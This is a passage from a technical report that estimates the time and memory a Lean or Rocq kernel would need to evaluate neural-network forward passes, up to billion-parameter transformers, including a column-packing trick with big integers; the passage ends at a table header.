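These times are for compiled code, which doesn't produce a theorem about any particular output. Rocq's bytecode machine does produce one, and it takes about as long for a multiply-add, 0.30 µs. FloatLib emulates its floats with proved software, whereas Rocq relies on the processor to compute them correctly.

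Tomar's ratio can serve as a check here too. Applied to FloatLib's 277 ns, it gives 28 to 277 µs for a multiply-add in the kernel. Counting steps gave 70 to 350 µs, so two quite different methods give the same order of magnitude.

FloatLib's measurements show that small number formats, which many language models use to save memory, do not always make software arithmetic faster. In the 8-bit formats of P3109, a proposed standard, an addition takes FloatLib nearly 5 µs because it computes with exact fractions. Converting a number from bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, to a 32-bit float takes 1.59 µs, more than ten times as long as adding two 32-bit floats. (These two times come from a different processor.) TensorLib, another Lean library, does the same conversion in about 0.27 µs by operating on the bits. For a network in a proof assistant, it would probably be better to convert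 all weights to integers beforehand and compute without floats.

TorchLean treats Lean's built-in floats as opaque to the kernel, but FloatLib uses Lean 4.34, which has logical models of the 32-bit and 64-bit types. These models define what each operation returns, and proofs can rely on them. FloatLib includes proofs that its own results agree with the models for addition and subtraction of finite numbers and for square roots. Lean users can therefore prove properties of a sum of built-in floats, although such a proof doesn't verify the processor's instructions.

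The kernel could evaluate a network with these floating-point models only if it can unfold them all the way down to arithmetic on natural numbers. Even then, it would be emulating floats, at roughly 70 to 350 µs per multiply-add. If the unfolding stops earlier, at a definition that does not compute, the models are useful for general proofs, but the kernel can't calculate a network's output with them.

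### Time per multiply-add

A forward pass through the MNIST network from *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* takes 668,672 multiply-adds. At these speeds, Rocq's kernel would need 668,672 × 0.105 µs = 0.07 seconds in native code and 0.2 seconds in bytecode. Lean's kernel would need 7 to 14 seconds with integer weights, and between 47 seconds and 4 minutes with emulated floats. A kernel-checked forward pass through a network of this size therefore looks feasible in both systems.

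The Cholesky test makes Rocq's figures optimistic for a neural network, though. The matrix R has 80,200 entries, and the algorithm uses each one in more than 250 multiply-adds on average, whereas a forward pass through a fully connected network uses each weight only once. Each multiply-add in the network therefore also requires reading a weight into the kernel and storing it there, and the figures below do not include that time.

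The rows for Lean's kernel are estimates from step counts, and those for Rocq are measured times divided by the number of operations. The measurements come from different machines, and the Arena's times are based on an assumed instruction rate. Differences between systems of less than about a factor of three therefore mean little.

| Engine | Numbers | Time per multiply-add | Basis | Does the kernel check the result? |
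|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean kernel | Natural numbers | At least 4 µs | 6 steps at 0.7 µs, from Lean Kernel Arena | Yes |
| Lean kernel | Integers | 10–21 µs | 14 to 30 steps at 0.7 µs | Yes |
| Lean kernel | Emulated 32-bit floats | 70–350 µs | 100 to 500 steps at 0.7 µs | Yes |
| Rocq bytecode | Emulated floats | 6.6 µs | Cholesky test, Bertholon and colleagues | Yes |
| Rocq bytecode | Primitive 64-bit floats | 0.30 µs | Cholesky test | Yes, trusting the processor's floats |
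| Rocq native code | Emulated floats | 1.3 µs | Cholesky test | Yes, trusting OCaml's compiler |
| Rocq native code | Primitive 64-bit floats | 0.105 µs | Cholesky test | Yes, trusting OCaml's compiler and the processor's floats |
| Compiled Lean, FloatLib | Emulated 32-bit floats | About 0.28 µs | Two additions at 138.6 ns | No |
| MPFR, in C | Emulated 32-bit floats | About 0.07 µs | Two additions at 34.1 ns | No |

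## How much memory do a network's weights take inside a kernel?

Before a kernel can multiply a weight by an input, the weight has to be part of a term, the data structure a proof assistant uses for expressions and proofs. An 8-bit weight takes 1 byte in a model file, but between 8 and several hundred bytes in a term, depending on the representation. The computation can temporarily need tens of thousands more bytes per weight.

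### How a kernel stores a term

A term consists of nodes that point to one another. Lean's documentation of its expression type lists about a dozen kinds of node, including variables, named constants, functions, number literals and applications. An application node has exactly one argument, so f x y takes two application nodes, one to apply f to x and another to apply the result to y.

Every node also carries a 64-bit word describing the expression below it. Half of this word is a hash, which helps the kernel find expressions it has already processed. Another 20 bits record whether the expression contains variables that still lack a value. On a 64-bit machine, an application node needs 8 bytes for this word, 8 for the pointer to the function and 8 for the pointer to the argument. Lean's memory manager adds an 8-byte header, bringing the total to 32 bytes.

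Nodes refer to each other by pointers, so several expressions can share the same node. The term is then a graph instead of a tree, and a number that occurs a thousand times needs only one node. Lean's files for external checkers also share expressions. In the old text format that *export format* documents, every expression has an index, and later lines refer to it by that index instead of repeating the expression.

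### Bytes per node

These files offer a way to estimate the size of a node. According to *Export format*, an exporter writes Lean's definitions and proofs to a file that other software can check without Lean. For mathlib's export of 112.1 million lines, Lean Kernel Arena lists the peak memory of each kernel:

```
export file:              5.9 GB ÷ 112.1 million = 53 bytes per line
official kernel, peak:    9.9 GB ÷ 112.1 million = 88 bytes per line
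gruszka, peak:            2.7 GB ÷ 112.1 million = 24 bytes per line
```

Among all the kernels that accept mathlib, the range is 22 bytes (kefir) to 120 (eink0rn).

A line can introduce a name, a type universe or a whole theorem instead of a node. In an example from the documentation of Lean's exporter, the expression "let x be the natural number zero, then return x" takes seven lines, three for names and four for nodes. Peak memory also includes hash tables and the results that a kernel keeps while it checks a proof. This probably explains why the official kernel needs 88 bytes per line when an application node takes 32. A kernel can go below 32 bytes by using shorter pointers or discarding proofs it has finished with.

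The figures are at least stable across ordinary libraries. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *always-decline*, an earlier export of Cedar, a formalised policy language, had 13.4 million lines and took up 728.6 MB, or 54 bytes per line. The official kernel's peak memory is 1.5 to 1.7 times the size of the file for mathlib, Lean's standard library and the computer science library cslib. A range of 24 to 88 bytes per node is therefore a reasonable basis for what follows, though either end could be off by about a factor of two.

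### One weight in five representations

Suppose that every weight is a whole number from 0 to 255. (Negative weights need one more node for the sign.) If the weights form a list, each one needs a list cell, which consists of two application nodes. The first applies the list constructor to the weight, and the second applies the result to the rest of the list. The weight itself comes on top:

- A unary number is a chain of successor nodes, so 200 takes 200 nodes. The average over all 256 values is about 128.
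- A number written with binary digits as constructors takes one node per digit, or about seven.
- A built-in literal takes one node, whatever the number. Lean's documentation notes that literals are not strictly necessary, since 2 is by definition the successor of the successor of zero, but that they save memory and speed up reduction.

Sharing removes these differences. The chain for 255 contains the chains for all smaller numbers, so 255 successor nodes are enough for every weight in the network. The first node of a list cell has only 256 possible forms, one for each weight value, and cells with equal weights can share it. Each weight then adds only one new node in all three cases.

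The differences return once the kernel starts to compute. A unit with 4,096 inputs, each also between 0 and 255, can have a weighted sum of up to 4,096 × 255 × 255, or about 266 million. Storing this sum takes one node as a literal, about 28 nodes in binary digits, and 266 million nodes in unary, which is 6 to 23 GB for a single number.

TorchLean's tensors are functions from indices to values, and George and colleagues deliberately leave open how a program stores the values. A function with a billion trained weights must still contain them in its body. The body could be a tree of tests such as "if i < 500, look in the left half, otherwise in the right half". By a hand count, each test takes about seven nodes in Lean, and n weights need n − 1 tests. If the function first picks a row of a matrix and then a column, all the rows can share the same column tests, which reduces the size to about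 two nodes per weight.

Rocq's primitive arrays are much more compact. Rocq's kernel is written in OCaml, where an array takes 8 bytes per entry, enough to hold a 63-bit integer. Lean also has an array type, but only compiled code stores it as a block of memory. Lean's kernel represents an array as a list in a wrapper, so TorchLean's operation that copies a tensor into an array would not save memory in the kernel.

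| Representation of an 8-bit weight | Nodes without sharing | Nodes with full sharing | Bytes with full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary number in a list | About 130 | 1 | 24–88 |
| Binary digits in a list | About 9 | 1 | 24–88 |
| Built-in literal in a list | 3 | 1 | 24–88 |
| Function that tests the index | About 8 | 2–7 | 48–620 |
| Entry of a Rocq primitive array | – | – | 8 |

For a billion 8-bit weights in a Lean list, the growth from the model file to the term looks like this:

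```
weights as bytes:                                   1 GB
source text, about 4 characters per weight:         4 GB
export file, one 53-byte line per weight:          53 GB
term with full sharing, 1 node per weight:   24 to 88 GB
term without sharing, 3 nodes per weight:   72 to 264 GB
```

Going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights halves the model file but barely shrinks the term, because 16-bit weights have only 65,536 possible values, so a billion of them can share nodes almost as well as 8-bit weights can. With 32-bit weights, most values in a large network are different, so each weight needs nearly all three nodes. A list wastes memory mainly because every weight needs its own cell, which packing many weights into one large integer would avoid.

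### Looking up a weight

A list also makes it slow to reach a particular weight, since the kernel has to walk past all the earlier ones. Breitner (2024), in *Faster Nat-indexed data structure for kernel reduction*, measured this for a tactic that looks up variables by number. In the test, Lean's kernel had to confirm the value of every entry in a list, and then do the same for a binary tree:

| Entries | List | Tree | Tree, with a look-up written for the kernel |
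|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.010 s | 0.011 s | 0.007 s |
| 64 | 0.120 s | 0.054 s | 0.039 s |
| 256 | 1.83 s | 0.33 s | 0.26 s |

Each doubling of the list makes the test take about four times as long. For 256 entries, the kernel walks past 256 × 255 ÷ 2 = 32,640 cells, which gives 56 µs per cell. If that rate held for a list of a billion weights, reaching a weight in the middle would take almost eight hours. A tree with a billion entries has about 30 levels, and at Breitner's speed a look-up would take about 5 milliseconds.

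A forward pass can avoid look-ups by going through the weights in order, as the function `dot` does. Still, the 56 µs figure suggests that the estimate of 10 to 21 µs per multiply-add for `dot` may be too low. Some of the extra time comes from the test, which has to decide an equation for every entry, and some comes from Lean translating ordinary recursive functions into a more complicated form for the kernel. The version in Breitner's last column avoids that translation and is about 20% faster.

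In the same thread, Mario Carneiro replaced the computation with an explicit proof of every step. This cut the time for the 256-entry list from 3.30 to 0.93 seconds on Carneiro's machine. But the kernel has to hold all of the proof's steps, about 32,000, in memory, whereas it can in principle discard a reduction step as soon as it has taken it.

### Getting the weights into Lean

Ordinary source code is also poorly suited to loading the weights. In *Help with understanding native_decide performance*, Cathcart Burn (2025) describes a proof about a shape's area that needed a 4 MB file with a list of just under 4,000 entries. Loading time seemed to grow with the square of the list's length, so Cathcart Burn split the list into 100 parts. At the same size of about 40 kB per part, the 4 GB of source text for a billion weights would have to be split into 100,000 parts.

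Kyle Miller, replying in the thread, suspected elaboration more than parsing. Parsing only recognises the structure of the text, while elaboration turns it into a term by working out what the programmer left implicit. For a plain "3", elaboration has to determine the number's type and find the conversion into that type. Doing this for every entry of a long list is slow, and each entry takes up several nodes in the resulting term where a bare literal would take up one.

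Miller suggested storing the data as a long string or one huge natural number, with a function to decode it. Another suggestion was a small program that reads a string and builds the term directly, without elaborating each number separately. Like a tactic, this program can stay outside the trusted computing base. Loading the data from a file at run time works for compiled evaluation, but the kernel cannot open files, so in-kernel evaluation requires the weights to be in the term before checking starts.

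A very long list is a deeply nested term. The billionth weight lies below a billion list cells, and a program that recurses through them runs out of stack space. Breitner had to raise Lean's recursion limit to 2,000 for a list of 256 numbers, and Cathcart Burn reports repeated stack overflow errors. Storing the weights as a list of rows or a tree keeps the nesting shallow.

### Memory that the computation adds

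The stored weights may take less memory than reduction does. The official kernel uses 3.5 GB for the GF(3) matrix product, and start-up accounts for only about 92 MB of that, judging by Lean Kernel Arena's figures for trivial files. The test file is 781.8 KB, according to the Lean Kernel Arena overview, or about 15,000 lines at 53 bytes per line. Those lines would take 1.3 MB as terms, so reduction used roughly 2,600 times as much memory as the terms themselves.

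Substitution is one cause. When the kernel applies a function to an argument, it can't overwrite the function's body, because other expressions may be using the same nodes. Instead, it builds a new copy with the argument in place of the variable. If the body of `dot` has 20 nodes that depend on its variables, this one substitution creates 20 new nodes, or 640 bytes, for every weight. The kernel doesn't copy the weights themselves, because a list of fixed numbers contains no variables, which it can check immediately from the 64-bit word.

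Caching is the other cause. The kernel stores expressions with their normal forms and types so that it can reuse them. This often helps in ordinary proofs, but in a forward pass almost every partial sum is new, so the kernel fills its memory with results it never reuses.

Other kernel designs don't clearly solve the problem. Kiota, a kernel written from scratch in Rust, needs 37% less memory than the official kernel for mathlib but 13% more for the matrix product (Lean Kernel Arena, *Checker "kiota"*). Nanobruijn avoids some copies by attaching an offset to a pointer instead of rewriting the variables below it (Lean Kernel Arena, *Checker "nanobruijn"*). It needs 31% less memory for mathlib but takes 60% more time for the matrix product.

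Memory use also depends on how the kernel frees memory. The official kernel counts the references to each node and can free a node when the count reaches zero. *Arena allocation for ITPs* (Chris B, 2020) describes a Rust kernel that instead allocates nodes in large blocks. This kernel ran three to four times as fast as other checkers and used less memory. In a long computation, however, allocating in blocks could use more memory, because a program usually frees such a block only as a whole, and all the intermediate results in it stay in memory until then.

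Dividing peak memory by checking time, after subtracting the amounts for a trivial file, shows how much the tests differ:

| Test, official kernel | File size | Peak memory | Time | Memory per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GF(3) matrix product | 781.8 KB | 3.5 GB | 1.82 s | 1.9 GB |
| magma-list-deep-n36 | 1.2 MB | 7.8 GB | 35.5 s | 0.22 GB |
| reachability | 18.1 MB | 1.6 GB | 23.5 s | 0.064 GB |
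| grind-field-kernel-cancel | 2.3 MB | 0.38 GB | 25.8 s | 0.011 GB |
| mathlib | 5.9 GB | 9.9 GB | 33.7 min | 0.005 GB |

The matrix product, the test most like a network layer, fills memory fastest. At 1.9 GB per second and 10 to 21 µs per multiply-add, each multiply-add adds 19 to 40 kB to memory. The MNIST network with 668,672 multiply-adds would need 13 to 27 GB, which a large workstation has. A billion multiply-adds in a single proof would need 19 to 40 TB, but if memory filled at the rate of grind-field-kernel-cancel, they would need only 110 to 230 GB. The estimate for multiply-adds is therefore far less certain than the one for the stored weights.

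Splitting the forward pass into many small theorems would avoid most of this. Lean's kernel starts each theorem with empty caches, which is presumably one reason mathlib's peak memory use stays so close to the size of its file. With one theorem per unit, a unit with 4,096 inputs would need at most 4,096 × 40 kB = 164 MB, and the kernel could reuse that memory for the next unit. The theorems' statements and proofs would remain in memory, but they are small if they refer to the weights by name.

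### A million, a billion and a trillion weights

If the computation runs in small pieces, the stored weights set the minimum memory needed. A million weights are no problem in any representation. A billion fit in an ordinary computer's memory as a Rocq array, or in a server's as a Lean list. A trillion would take terabytes even in Rocq. Lean's kernel also relies on a 32-bit hash to tell expressions apart quickly. The hash has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a trillion nodes would average more than 200 per value, and the kernel could no longer tell them apart quickly.

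Each total in the table is the bytes per weight derived above times the number of weights. The totals are for 8-bit weights with full sharing, and they exclude the memory for the computation.

| Weights | Rocq primitive array (8 bytes each) | Lean list of literals (24–88 bytes) | Lean function that tests the index (48–620 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 MB | 24–88 MB | 48–620 MB |
| 1 billion | 8 GB | 24–88 GB | 48–620 GB |
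| 1 trillion | 8 TB | 24–88 TB | 48–620 TB |

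## Can a kernel do thousands of multiplications in one step?

The estimates for Lean so far assume that the kernel multiplies one weight by one input at a time. Each multiply-add takes several microseconds, most of which the kernel spends unfolding, substituting and matching. The multiplication itself is a single built-in step that accepts numbers of any length, so a programmer can pack a whole column of weights into one long number and multiply them all by the same input in one step.

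### The built-in operations

Lean's kernel passes arithmetic on number literals to a library for integers of unlimited size, usually the C library GMP, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers*. An older manual page, Lean's *Natural numbers*, illustrates this by multiplying three numbers of about 20 digits each.

Only some functions get this treatment. When Mr Proof (2025), in *Way to turn off integer optimisations?*, asked which parts of Lean rely on unverified fast code, Robin Arnez replied with a list of the 15 functions that the kernel accelerates:

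- successor, addition, subtraction, multiplication and power;
- division, remainder and greatest common divisor;
- the tests "equal" and "less than or equal";
- bitwise and, or and exclusive or;
- left shift and right shift.

Lists and arrays are not on it.

### Packing a column

A layer without biases computes yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ for every row i of its weight matrix. Suppose that all weights and inputs are non-negative integers, and choose a base B larger than any output can be. Column j of the matrix then becomes one number, with its weights as digits in base B:

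Cⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ Bⁱ

Multiplying each column by its input and adding the results gives

Σⱼ xⱼ Cⱼ = Σⱼ Σᵢ xⱼ wᵢⱼ Bⁱ = Σᵢ (Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ) Bⁱ = Σᵢ yᵢ Bⁱ

Every output is smaller than B, so nothing carries over from one digit to the next, and the digits of the sum are exactly the outputs.

For example, take a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (4, 1), the inputs 5 and 6, and B = 100:

```
columns:      C₀ = 2 + 4·100 = 402      C₁ = 3 + 1·100 = 103
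packed sum:   5·402 + 6·103  = 2010 + 618 = 2628
digits:       28 and 26
check:        2·5 + 3·6 = 28            4·5 + 1·6 = 26
```

Two multiplications replace four. With 4,096 rows, each multiplication would replace 4,096.

Negative weights need an offset. Adding a constant k to every weight makes them all non-negative and raises every output by k times the sum of the inputs. The program has to subtract this amount again, and it can get the sum of the inputs from the same computation by adding a row of ones to the matrix. With rows (2, −3) and (−4, 1), k = 4 and the same inputs, the shifted rows are (6, 1) and (0, 5):

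```
columns:      C₀ = 6 + 0·100 + 1·10000 = 10006
              C₁ = 1 + 5·100 + 1·10000 = 10501
packed sum:   5·10006 + 6·10501 = 113036
digits:       36, 30 and 11
outputs:      36 − 4·11 = −8            30 − 4·11 = −14
```

Negative inputs can have an offset too. The correction then also depends on the sum of each row's weights, which the programmer can compute in advance.

To use this in a proof by computation, somebody has to prove once, as its soundness theorem, that the digits of the packed sum equal the outputs whenever B is large enough.

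### The price of a 4,096 × 4,096 layer

With weights and inputs from 0 to 255, an output is at most 4,096 × 255 × 255 = 266,342,400, just below 2²⁸. A digit therefore needs 28 bits, and a column takes 4,096 × 28 bits = 14,336 bytes. The whole matrix takes 59 MB, or 3.5 bytes per weight, compared with 24 to 88 bytes for a weight in a Lean list. 4-bit weights would save little, because the outputs would still need 24-bit digits.

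The layer takes 4,096 long multiplications and 4,096 long additions. A timing by Guninski (2026), in *Matrix squaring and multiplication significantly faster over ZZ versus GF(p)*, gives a rough speed for long integers. Squaring a 200 × 200 matrix with entries of about 200 bits took 188 ms. Done the ordinary way, that is 200³ = 8 million multiply-adds of numbers that fill four 64-bit words each:

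```
time per long multiply-add:    188 ms ÷ 8 million = 23.5 ns
word products in each:         4 × 4              = 16
time per word product:         23.5 ns ÷ 16       ≈ 1.5 ns
```

The rate could be off by a factor of several, because the software may use a more efficient matrix algorithm than the estimate assumes. Multiplying a packed column of 1,792 words by a one-word input takes 1,792 word products, or about 2.6 µs. An addition should take no longer.

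The kernel's overhead comes on top. Each column takes at least the six steps that `dot` needed for each weight, or perhaps twelve with the unfolding of signs and recursion. At 0.7 µs per step, this comes to 4.2 to 8.4 µs:

```
arithmetic per column:     2 × 2.6 µs           = 5.2 µs
overhead per column:       6 to 12 × 0.7 µs     = 4.2 to 8.4 µs
4,096 columns:             4,096 × 9.4–13.6 µs  ≈ 0.04 to 0.06 s
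```

| 4,096 × 4,096 matrix product in Lean's kernel | One multiply-add at a time | Packed columns |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| Time | 2.8 to 5.9 minutes | 0.04 to 0.06 s |
| Memory for the weights | 0.4 to 1.5 GB | 59 MB |
| Intermediate results, if the kernel keeps them all | 320 to 670 GB | 0.12 GB |

(The middle column uses 10 to 21 µs and 19 to 40 kB per integer multiply-add, the estimates from the Arena's tests.)

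Packing makes the matrix product roughly 3,000 to 9,000 times faster. Even if long arithmetic took five times as long as assumed here, the product would take about 0.14 seconds. The time per multiply-add falls to 2 or 3 ns, compared with 105 ns for Rocq's native code with primitive floats, although Lean's kernel is much slower at almost everything else.

Nobody seems to have timed column packing inside a kernel, so these figures are calculated. The idea is an old one that computer algebra systems use to multiply polynomials, under the name Kronecker substitution. They pack the coefficients of each polynomial into a long integer, multiply the two integers and read off the digits of the result. Scheinerman (2024), in *Fast Computation of Permanents over F3 via F2 Arithmetic*, uses a related packing for the integers modulo 3. It stores a vector as a pair of integers and does arithmetic on all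 its entries at once with bitwise operations, which made a compiled Julia program for matrix permanents about 80 times faster.

The GF(3) matrix product in Lean Kernel Arena may already pack its entries in a similar way. The fastest kernels gain little on this test. That could be because the entries are packed and the test spends most of its time in a big-integer library, but it could also be because the test is limited by memory. If the test does pack its entries, the figure of 19 to 40 kB per multiply-add, which comes from its memory use, may not apply to weights in a list.

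### Between two matrix products

The next layer multiplies each of its inputs by a different column, so the program has to unpack the sum into separate numbers. For each digit, it extracts the lowest 28 bits with a mask and shifts the rest of the number to the right. At the same 6 to 12 steps per digit, plus about a microsecond for each shift, unpacking 4,096 digits takes 0.02 to 0.04 seconds, nearly as long as the matrix product.

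Lean's kernel evaluates expressions only as it needs them, so it may substitute the unevaluated sum into the expression for every digit. If it then fails to reuse the result, it computes the matrix product 4,096 times, which takes about three to four minutes. Splitting the proof into two theorems avoids this. The first states that the sum equals a particular 14,336-byte literal, and the second unpacks that literal.

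ReLU takes almost no extra time. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean returns 0 when the result would be negative, as The Lean Language Reference specifies. Subtracting the offset from an unpacked digit therefore applies ReLU in the same step: 36 − 44 gives 0, which is also what ReLU makes of −8. The program can even do this for all digits at once, before unpacking them, if each digit has one spare bit at the top:

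1. Set every spare bit to 1 with a bitwise "or".
2. Subtract the offset from all digits in one long subtraction. The spare bits keep a digit from borrowing from its neighbour, and a spare bit is still 1 afterwards only where the result is not negative.
3. Turn the remaining spare bits into a mask, using a bitwise "and", a shift and a multiplication.
4. Apply the mask with another bitwise "and", which sets the negative outputs to 0.

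These are six operations on long numbers, whatever the number of units.

Rescaling brings the 28-bit outputs back to 8 bits. If the whole layer shares one scale and that scale is a power of two, a shift and a mask rescale every digit at once. If each row has its own scale, the program has to multiply and shift each output after unpacking. It also has to compare each rescaled output with 255 and cap any that are larger.

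Packing does not help with operations that treat each value differently, such as squaring each value or dividing it by another. Transformers use several such operations. Integer-only inference, which engineers use to run models on chips without floating-point hardware, replaces them with approximations that need only whole numbers.

Softmax is one such operation. It turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum. An integer version first subtracts the largest score, so that only exponentials of the form 2⁻ᵗ remain after a change of base. It then splits t into a whole part z and a fraction f. Dividing by 2ᶻ is a right shift, and a short polynomial takes care of the fraction:

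2⁻ᶠ ≈ 1 − 0.6716 f + 0.1716 f²

This is accurate to about 0.002 for f between 0 and 1. The program stores the coefficients and f as integers, for example in units of 1/65,536. By a hand count, each score needs about 15 built-in operations and 30 to 50 steps in total, which take 21 to 35 µs. For one attention head and a text of 1,000 tokens, softmax takes 0.02 to 0.035 seconds. At the low end of both estimates, that is more than half as long as the packed 4,096 × 4,096 product takes.

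Attention also multiplies by matrices that the model computes during the run, so the program has to pack them as it runs, with at least a shift and an addition for each entry. Packing reduces the total work only if the program reuses the packed matrix for several later tokens.

Normalisation rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard size. It requires the sum of their squares, one square root, and one division per entry. At 12 to 24 steps per entry, a vector of 4,096 entries takes 0.03 to 0.07 seconds, again about as long as the packed matrix product. The square root hardly adds to this, but the kernel has to be able to reduce it. In August 2025, Renshaw reported in *Nat.sqrt no longer reduces definitionally* that a proof by computation that √3 rounds down to 1 had stopped working after a library update. The new square root function called a base-2 logarithm that the kernel could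 not unfold. A program for in-kernel evaluation is safer with its own square root function that repeats Newton's method a fixed number of times.

Many language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, and these also require the kernel to evaluate a polynomial or an exponential for every unit. Once the matrices are packed, the kernel therefore spends much of its time on individual activations. A layer has thousands of activations, compared with millions of weights.

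### What the method adds to trust

Packing adds no new software to Lean's trusted computing base, because the kernel already uses the big-integer library for ordinary proofs about numbers. The proofs still depend on that library being correct. The Lean Language Reference warns that the kernel could become unsound if its built-in operations differ from their definitions.

Kernels also rarely have to handle very long numbers, and some fail on them. The kernel described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* has its own big-integer code and runs out of time on both the GF(3) product and a test called "nat-shift-huge". Another kernel, sokonanoda, crashes on "nat-shift-huge". The list of accelerated functions can also cause errors. The tenet-jvm kernel accepts an invalid proof in the test "nat-log2-not-native-bad", which, judging by its name, detects kernels that wrongly treat the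 logarithm as built-in.

In the thread that Mr Proof started, Henrik Böving says that a flaw in GMP might let someone prove False in the official kernel, but that independent kernels could still detect it. One of these, nanoda, uses a different big-integer library, written entirely in Rust. Another kernel, lean4lean, is written in Lean and would help less, because it uses the same big-integer optimisations as the official one. It does guard against a different error by checking that the built-in operations have the expected definitions, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*.

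The method works only for integer-quantised models, whose weights and activations are whole numbers multiplied by fixed scales. For these, the theorem can match the deployed program exactly, provided both use the same rescaling and approximations. The order of the additions makes no difference, because the outputs of a 4,096-input layer fit into the 32-bit integers in which such programs usually add up their products. A floating-point model rounds after individual operations, which a long addition cannot reproduce because it adds all the digits exactly. The kernel would have to emulate every multiply-add in such a model separately, at 70 to 350 µs each.

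## What would one forward pass of a billion-parameter transformer cost?

Lean's kernel would need about four hours per token to run a transformer with a billion weights if it did every multiply-add separately, and perhaps 20 seconds with packed columns. Both figures are the number of operations multiplied by the time per operation, so they hold only if the total time grows in proportion to the number of operations, which it doesn't if the theorem is carelessly written.

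### Counting the operations

A transformer has L layers, which pass a vector of d numbers from one to the next. The number d is the model's width. Most of the multiply-adds involve a trained weight. A layer has about c·d² weights, where c is typically between 12 and 16. Attention adds work that depends on the context, the n tokens that the model can look back at. Comparing the current token with all of them takes n·d multiply-adds in each layer, and combining information from them takes another n·d. After the last layer, the model computes a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. The total for one token is

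multiply-adds ≈ c·L·d² + V·d + 2·L·n·d

The first two terms together are close to the number of active parameters, the weights that the model uses for one token.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with 998.3 million parameters, 15 layers, a width d of 1,664 and 16 attention heads. It also describes an 8.5-billion-parameter variant with 16 times as many weights in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately. The difference in parameter count implies that the dense model's feed-forward part has about 12·d² weights per layer. Attention normally takes another 4·d². The remaining 334 million parameters match the size of two matrices for a vocabulary of about 100,300 tokens. One of these is used only to look up the input token, which requires no multiplication.

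```
feed-forward weights:     12 · 15 · 1,664²          = 498 million
attention weights:         4 · 15 · 1,664²          = 166 million
scores for the vocabulary: 100,300 · 1,664          = 167 million
attention, 1,000 tokens:   2 · 15 · 1,000 · 1,664   =  50 million
total:                                              ≈ 881 million
```

The kernel also has to evaluate exponentials, square roots and divisions. Softmax takes one exponential per context token in each head of each layer, or 15 × 16 × 1,000 = 240,000. A typical feed-forward part of this size has 6,656 units with a smooth activation function, which adds about 100,000 exponentials over all the layers. Normalising the vector twice per layer and once at the end takes 31 square roots. There are about 390,000 divisions, one for each exponential and one for each entry of a normalised vector.

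With 8-bit weights and the step counts from the earlier estimates, Lean's kernel would spend its time as follows:

| Operation | Number per token | Multiply-adds done separately | Packed columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds with weights | 831 million | 2.3–4.8 h | 1.8–2.6 s |
| Multiply-adds over the context | 50 million | 8–17 min | 1.1–2.3 s |
| Unpacking the results | 665,000 | – | 3.5–6.3 s |
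| Softmax | 240,000 | 5.0–8.4 s | 5.0–8.4 s |
| Activation functions | 100,000 | 2.1–3.5 s | 2.1–3.5 s |
| Normalisation | 52,000 | 0.4–0.9 s | 0.4–0.9 s |
| Total | | 2.4–5.1 h | 14–24 s |

If the kernel does the multiply-adds separately, they take more than 99.9% of the time. With packing, the weights account for only about an eighth of the time and softmax for more than a third, so context length starts to matter at much shorter contexts. At 1,000 tokens, about half of the packed version's time already depends on the context. Without packing, attention over the context doesn't take as much time as the weights until about 16,700 tokens.

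These figures also assume that the intermediate results for the 999 earlier tokens are available. For each earlier token, attention uses two vectors per layer, called the key and the value. A theorem can take these vectors as given, but then it holds only for those vectors. To start from the text of a 1,000-token prompt, the kernel has to process every token, which takes about as much work as checking a 1,000-token answer.

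### Active and total parameters

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, a width of 768 and about 124 million parameters. With c = 12 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it needs 124 million multiply-adds for its weights and 18 million more for a context of 1,000 tokens.

For larger models, attention over 1,000 tokens adds only a few percent to the multiply-adds, because the number of weights grows with the square of the model's width, while the work of attention grows in proportion to the width. The number of active parameters is therefore a good enough estimate of the multiply-adds per token. The largest of the small dense models in Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) has 14 billion parameters, so it needs about 14 billion multiply-adds per token.

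Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts. Their feed-forward parts are split into many blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* gives that model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Mistral AI released the weights in October 2026, as its *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports, so anyone could in principle load them into a proof assistant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and also uses 49 billion per token.

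| Model | All parameters | Multiply-adds per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.14 billion |
| Dense model with 15 layers | 998 million | 0.88 billion |
| Mistral's dense 14B model | 14 billion | 14 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |

A model's total size is therefore a poor guide to how long a forward pass takes. labindex's *Mistral Medium 3.5* lists that model as dense, with 128 billion parameters. It is an eighth the size of Mistral Large 4 but needs 2.6 times as many multiply-adds per token.

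Total size still determines the memory needed for a long answer. Over 1,000 tokens, the router will probably use nearly every expert, so the kernel will have to load all their weights. For a single token, the theorem could leave the unused experts' weights as variables and hold for any values, so the kernel would have to load only the 49 billion active weights. DeepSeek stores its expert weights with 4 bits and most others with 8, which makes the model file smaller but hardly changes the size of a Lean list.

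Attention can also require much less computation than the formula suggests. With a context of one million tokens, according to NVIDIA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, because it compresses the stored information about earlier tokens. Proofs about such a model would have to reproduce the compression exactly.

### Time, memory and money

A 1,000-token answer has an average context of about 500 tokens. Generating it with the 15-layer dense model takes 1,000 × 831 million + 25 billion ≈ 856 billion multiply-adds.

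The costs in the table are calculated from computer rental prices of 5 cents per hour for a processor core and half a cent per hour for each gigabyte of memory. Actual prices vary by provider. The last column shows which resource runs out first for a 1,000-token answer on a machine with 1 TB of memory and a one-week time limit.

| Model | Engine and numbers | One token | 1,000-token answer | Memory for all weights | Runs out first |
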